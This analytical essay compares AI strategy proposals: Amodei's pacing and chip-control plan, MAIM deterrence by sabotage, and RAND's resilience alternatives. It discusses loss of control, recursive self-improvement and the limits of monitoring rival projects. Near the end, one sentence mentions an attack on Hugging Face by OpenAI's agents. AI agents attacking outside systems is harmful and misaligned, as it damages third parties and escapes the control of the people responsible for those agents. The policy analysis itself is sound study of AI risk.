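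Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities, not halting training, so that developers have time to make their models safe and outsiders can confirm it. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

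Of the essay's three steps, only the one on outside evaluators binds Anthropic. The company committed to giving evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Coordination among companies in democracies, which would include limits on the speed of progress, would require other companies to agree and governments to remove legal obstacles. Coordination with authoritarian states is a matter for governments. The September commitment therefore let outsiders see how fast Anthropic was progressing but did not require the company to slow down.

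As Bauschard summarises Amodei's argument, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects could pull ahead. Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months, which is too short for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants.

So he also proposes to slow China. In the essay, he asks Washington for much the same controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to overseas data centres as Anthropic requested in May, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei believed such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

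Amodei has thus revised the "scaling quickly" part of his 2024 strategy but kept its chip controls. He has conceded a good deal to Tegmark by accepting that building AI at full speed could leave no one able to control it. But he still wants democracies to build powerful AI first, and he relies on evaluators and speed limits rather than the numerical guarantee Tegmark would require.

### From an essay to a 14-day wait

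In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also admitted to a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Amodei wrote that this works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by doing this Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its idea of the top is still woefully inadequate. Tegmark has much the same worry about countries.

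Anthropic then announced some slowdown measures of its own, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The wait binds the company, but it is a small step. Even if Anthropic produced a new model every two months, the waits would add up to twelve weeks a year, and other work could continue during them.

On 6 December Amodei opposed a pause by the United States alone. He called the chance of China joining a global pause "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a slowdown was more realistic, in which democracies would regulate their own companies and constrain China with export and security measures, while China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among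 Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted a pause agreement would last.

The slowdown he prefers requires less diplomacy than a pause because each side would act for its own reasons, as in Tegmark's plan for national standards. But it depends on the party fearing its own AI more than it fears falling behind America, and Amodei's proposals on chips give the party more reason to fear falling behind.

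### Beijing's response and the question of motive

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The phrase "Cold War script" comes from Stan's headline, not the ministry's quoted remarks, but some Western commentators also saw a likeness to the Cold War. The Decoder had already described Amodei's June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Stan says the ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. But two months later Washington restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked, so the ministry had some reason to take him seriously.

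Chinese state media focused on Anthropic's commercial interests. In a report carried by People's Daily Online, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market.

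American critics raised the same suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly answers that objection.

Commercial interest explains some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Limits on chips and distillation hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. A speed limit for every American lab would hold Anthropic back too, though it could also protect a company that was already in front. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both welcomed the September essay, which makes it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic over its American rivals, but it could still favour all the established companies over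 newcomers. The embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait are the best evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic accepted them before its competitors had to.

Other critics think Amodei is too soft on Beijing. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states this complaint in its title. The complaint is strongest if American companies slow down before the chip controls work.

### Can chip denial and an agreement with China go together?

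Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, calls Amodei's position contradictory because he admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that competition between the United States and China has already hindered progress towards an international safety framework. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities and is undermining cooperation. Bauschard warns that a widening lead might also frighten Beijing into acting before it is too late.

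The two governments have still talked while the controls were in force. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed AI guardrails and planned a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Beijing was interested because of America's lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By November, the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first strategic arms agreements in 1972, while Western countries were still restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

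These examples show that chip controls don't prevent all cooperation. But China gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a hotline or a protocol against terrorists. It would give up much more under the "verified slowdown" by both countries that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. If both sides slowed equally, China would stay just as far behind. The Soviet Union was close to parity in nuclear weapons when it signed in 1972, so the precedent is weakest on this point.

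Chip controls also make verification easier in one way and harder in another. A country with fewer chips has fewer places to hide a secret project, but a country that has smuggled in some of its chips won't want to show inspectors where they are.

China would probably want something in return for slowing down while it was behind, and access to chips is the obvious thing to offer. Amodei rules out that offer by wanting to keep export controls in place even during negotiations. He has reason to, because nobody could recall the chips if China accepted them and then broke the agreement. Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because a data centre outside China could cut off the service. The American licensing rule of November 2026 could allow such a trade, with licences that depended on China's compliance, but Amodei wants Washington to crack down on remote access too.

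## How does the strategy compare with deterrence by sabotage?

China could also respond to a growing American lead by trying to sabotage the projects behind it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect any major power facing a rival's growing lead to at least threaten sabotage, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) they propose a system of deterrence based on that threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

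### How the deterrent would work

A state whose rival is close to building superintelligence has reason to stop the project, even without knowing whether the rival is more likely to keep control of it or lose control. A rival that keeps control may soon have weapons that nobody can resist, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces, while a loss of control would endanger everyone. Promises wouldn't do much to reassure the state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

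*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an "intelligence recursion" as the most worrying development. In a recursion, AIs do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI, so today's AI-assisted research doesn't count. A lead of a few months could then become an overwhelming advantage.

A state worried about a rival's AI project would start with espionage, which intelligence agencies carry out anyway. It could then escalate to covert sabotage of the rival's training runs, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frontier projects are vulnerable to all of this because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most labs have lax security. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), every major power knows that the others can disable its project, so a bid for dominance is likely to fail and governments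 may decide against making one.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the threat to be stable unless governments manage it. They want states to tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a minor intrusion for the start of a war. Building large data centres away from cities would limit deaths from an attack. They also want states to avoid hardening their projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections and checks on where chips are could later replace some of the spying.

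The paper's strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation aims mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and developers would protect their models from theft and misuse. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a conflict over Taiwan cuts off the supply. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore happy for the United States to compete in AI, but they object to a bid for monopoly.

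### Would a rival attack before the coalition could bargain?

Their main example of such a bid is the "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI that a US congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024 (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Hendrycks and colleagues reply that such a project would be easy to see and to attack, and that China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. They mention an international consortium in passing but do not analyse a coalition of democracies.

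Amodei's coalition isn't a monopoly in quite the same sense, since it would have many members and share AI's benefits. Beijing might not care much about the difference, because the coalition would still seek military superiority. Amodei did not discuss in 2024 what an adversary might do while the coalition was gaining its lead. If states behave as MAIM describes, a coalition that nears a decisive lead invites attack before it can use the lead to bargain. Its own members might be uneasy too. Hendrycks and Khoja think even allies would have good reason to worry about a state that began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them as well.

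*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argues that China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. A gap of about seven months has not provoked an open attack. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would give the coalition more leverage and, for the same reason, give China more to fear.

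The rival may also have to act early. Michael Mazarr of RAND notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then block the attack. If so, the coalition is in the most danger before its lead is decisive. Under Amodei's 2024 plan, the worst adversaries receive their offer last, after the coalition has isolated them, but they would need a good offer much sooner.

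Mazarr sees little sign that states actually think this way. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, and according to most reports Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But he was writing before the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026, and successful covert sabotage might never become public. The evidence is therefore stronger against MAIM as a description of the present than as a forecast.

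Schmidt has argued for both sides of this comparison. Three months before the MAIM paper, he, Zelikow and colleagues urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The two positions are compatible if an advantage can stop short of dominance. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by the MAIM authors, describes the scheme as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" but warns that rivals would not stand by if an American monopoly were imminent. Nobody has said how large an advantage can get before a rival treats it as a coming monopoly.

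### An illustration: sabotage or the bargain?

The rival's choice between sabotage and the coalition's bargain depends partly on how likely sabotage is to succeed. To use invented numbers, suppose the rival values successful sabotage at 100, failed sabotage at 0 and the bargain at 60, and that an attempt subtracts 10 whether or not it works. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* − 10 on average, which is more than 60 only if *p* is above 70%.

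Now suppose the rival sees only a 50% chance that the coalition will keep its promise, and a broken promise is worth 0. The bargain is then worth 30, and the rival attacks if its chance of success is above 40%. A rival with a 50% chance of success would now attack, even though the coalition is no weaker than before.

The coalition could try to compensate by threatening war. If failed sabotage led to a war that the rival valued at −100, the thresholds would rise:

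| Result of failed sabotage | Rival trusts the offer | Rival gives the offer even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Project survives, no war (0) | Attacks above 70% | Attacks above 40% |
| War (−100) | Attacks above 85% | Attacks above 70% |

With these numbers, the threat of war exactly offsets the doubt about the promise. The threat is a risky substitute for trust, because the coalition might have to go to war. The entente's stability therefore depends on a believable promise as well as on strength.

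The coalition would struggle to make its offer believable, because the stronger it becomes, the less a rival can do about a broken promise. A larger lead may therefore make the offer less trustworthy even as it makes sabotage harder. The coalition could hand over something valuable early, but Amodei rules out chips, and Beijing would trust rented computing power less because Washington could cut it off.

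The example leaves out the option of continuing to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare that option with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is the cost of attacking, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, and *D* is the damage from retaliation. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 9,100 if it has a 10% chance. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make waiting the better choice.

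Waiting has no such advantage in the paper's model of an AGI race. Whoever comes second gets almost nothing and still suffers the full disaster if the leader's AI escapes control, so fear of that disaster doesn't hold anyone back. This result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates completely. Amodei's bargain is meant to make second place worth having, while MAIM is meant to stop anyone from finishing first.

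### The two strategies side by side

| | Entente strategy | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A clear lead for democracies, including military superiority | Mutual restraint, with no state able to dominate |
| Role of chip controls | Slow adversaries and widen the lead | Keep chips from rogue actors and help states check on one another |
| What the rival is offered | A share of AI's benefits if it stops competing | Protection from domination if it accepts the same limits |
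| What must be observable | The size of the lead, and whether each side keeps its promises | How close each project is to superintelligence, early enough to stop it |
| How it can fail | The lead is too small, the rival distrusts the offer or attacks, or the coalition loses control of its AI | A state misses a secret project, attacks on a false alarm, or starts a war |

The two strategies would lead to very different worlds. A successful MAIM regime would leave the Chinese Communist Party in power, with AI roughly as good as anyone's. Amodei rejected that kind of balance in January 2026 because each bloc could still use AI to repress its own people. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also count this as a drawback of MAIM, because fixing the balance of power would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

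Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) deals more directly with loss of control, Tegmark's main worry about the entente. Under MAIM, a foreign government has reason to stop a reckless American project as well as a hostile one. The 2024 version of the entente had no such outside check.

Amodei's later proposals bring his strategy closer to deterrence by sabotage. The speed limit he suggested in November 2026 would prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is essentially the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter. If American companies obeyed such a limit and China could confirm it, China would have less reason to attack. Under MAIM, states could also respond to a broken agreement by disabling the offending project, which matters to Amodei because he doubts that a pause would last. But he still wants chip controls to widen the American lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues predict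 that a rival will find a widening lead intolerable.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Critics have objected that a deterrent needs a clear line and that AI development doesn't provide one. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that talks between governments can refine it. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

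The grid example is weaker than it looks, because a government can see that its power is out before it decides how to respond. Under MAIM it has to act before the harm occurs, based on a judgement about what a foreign lab is about to do. The recursion line is also getting harder to draw, because labs seem to be approaching full automation gradually as AI does more of the work on its own successors. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that a recursion might last only days or weeks, which would be too short to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

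In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have got. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would help by giving states a reason to accept inspections.

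They are right that the problem doesn't begin with MAIM. But MAIM gives states another reason to hide their projects, because a rival can sabotage only what it can find. Events since their reply have mostly supported the critics' case. Kaplan's figures show that outsiders had overestimated the computing power behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the largest labs hold stronger models than the public has seen. Smaller training runs don't need the world's largest data centres, which makes them easier to hide. A recursion would be harder to hide, because running a huge number of AI researchers takes many chips.

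Attacks could also escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat to sabotage an American project would be a bluff. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do not count MAIM as a form of racing, because it would slow both sides. But they warn that better cyberdefence could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

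Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised attacks. That seems true if governments are going to attack anyway. The argument is less persuasive if the doctrine makes attacks respectable, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of them.

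Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little incentive to stop. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This is a reasonable case for MAIM as a way to slow a rival down, but it implies that the threat alone might not stop one.

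The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn the most criticism. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made mutual assured destruction work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it and the ability to strike back. For each one, they find that MAIM lacks it or that it's doubtful that MAIM has it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state disables a dangerous project before it succeeds, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. This answers the objections about attribution and striking back, but the comparison raises a new difficulty because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States and China both do.

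### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, so he would make AI projects harder to attack. Under his alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it.

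MAIM and the RAND proposals therefore give opposite advice on protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would see heavy protection as a sign that a state was preparing to dominate, while Mazarr sees it as a way to remove the temptation to attack. Mazarr's view depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains a sudden, complete advantage. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits well with his prediction of a series of smaller dangers along the way, but the faster progress since then fits his gradual timetable less well.

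Resilience would suit part of Amodei's plan. The coalition's tasks already include secure data centres and shared cyberdefence. These would make the rival's sabotage less likely to succeed, and they don't require superiority. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others don't think it means to subjugate them, but that is hard to combine with the military superiority that serves as Amodei's stick.

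RAND's *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith, describes how people chose between these approaches in exercises where they advised the American government during an imagined AI crisis. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach "an entente with China", which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei means by the word.

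*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for goals that both camps could accept and proposes two: a world in which people living alongside AI keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building that world possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the report at Fudan University under the same title, highlights its claim that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to decide its own future. Beijing would be more likely to accept a bargain that protected this ability for both countries than one that ended in Amodei's "eternal 1991".
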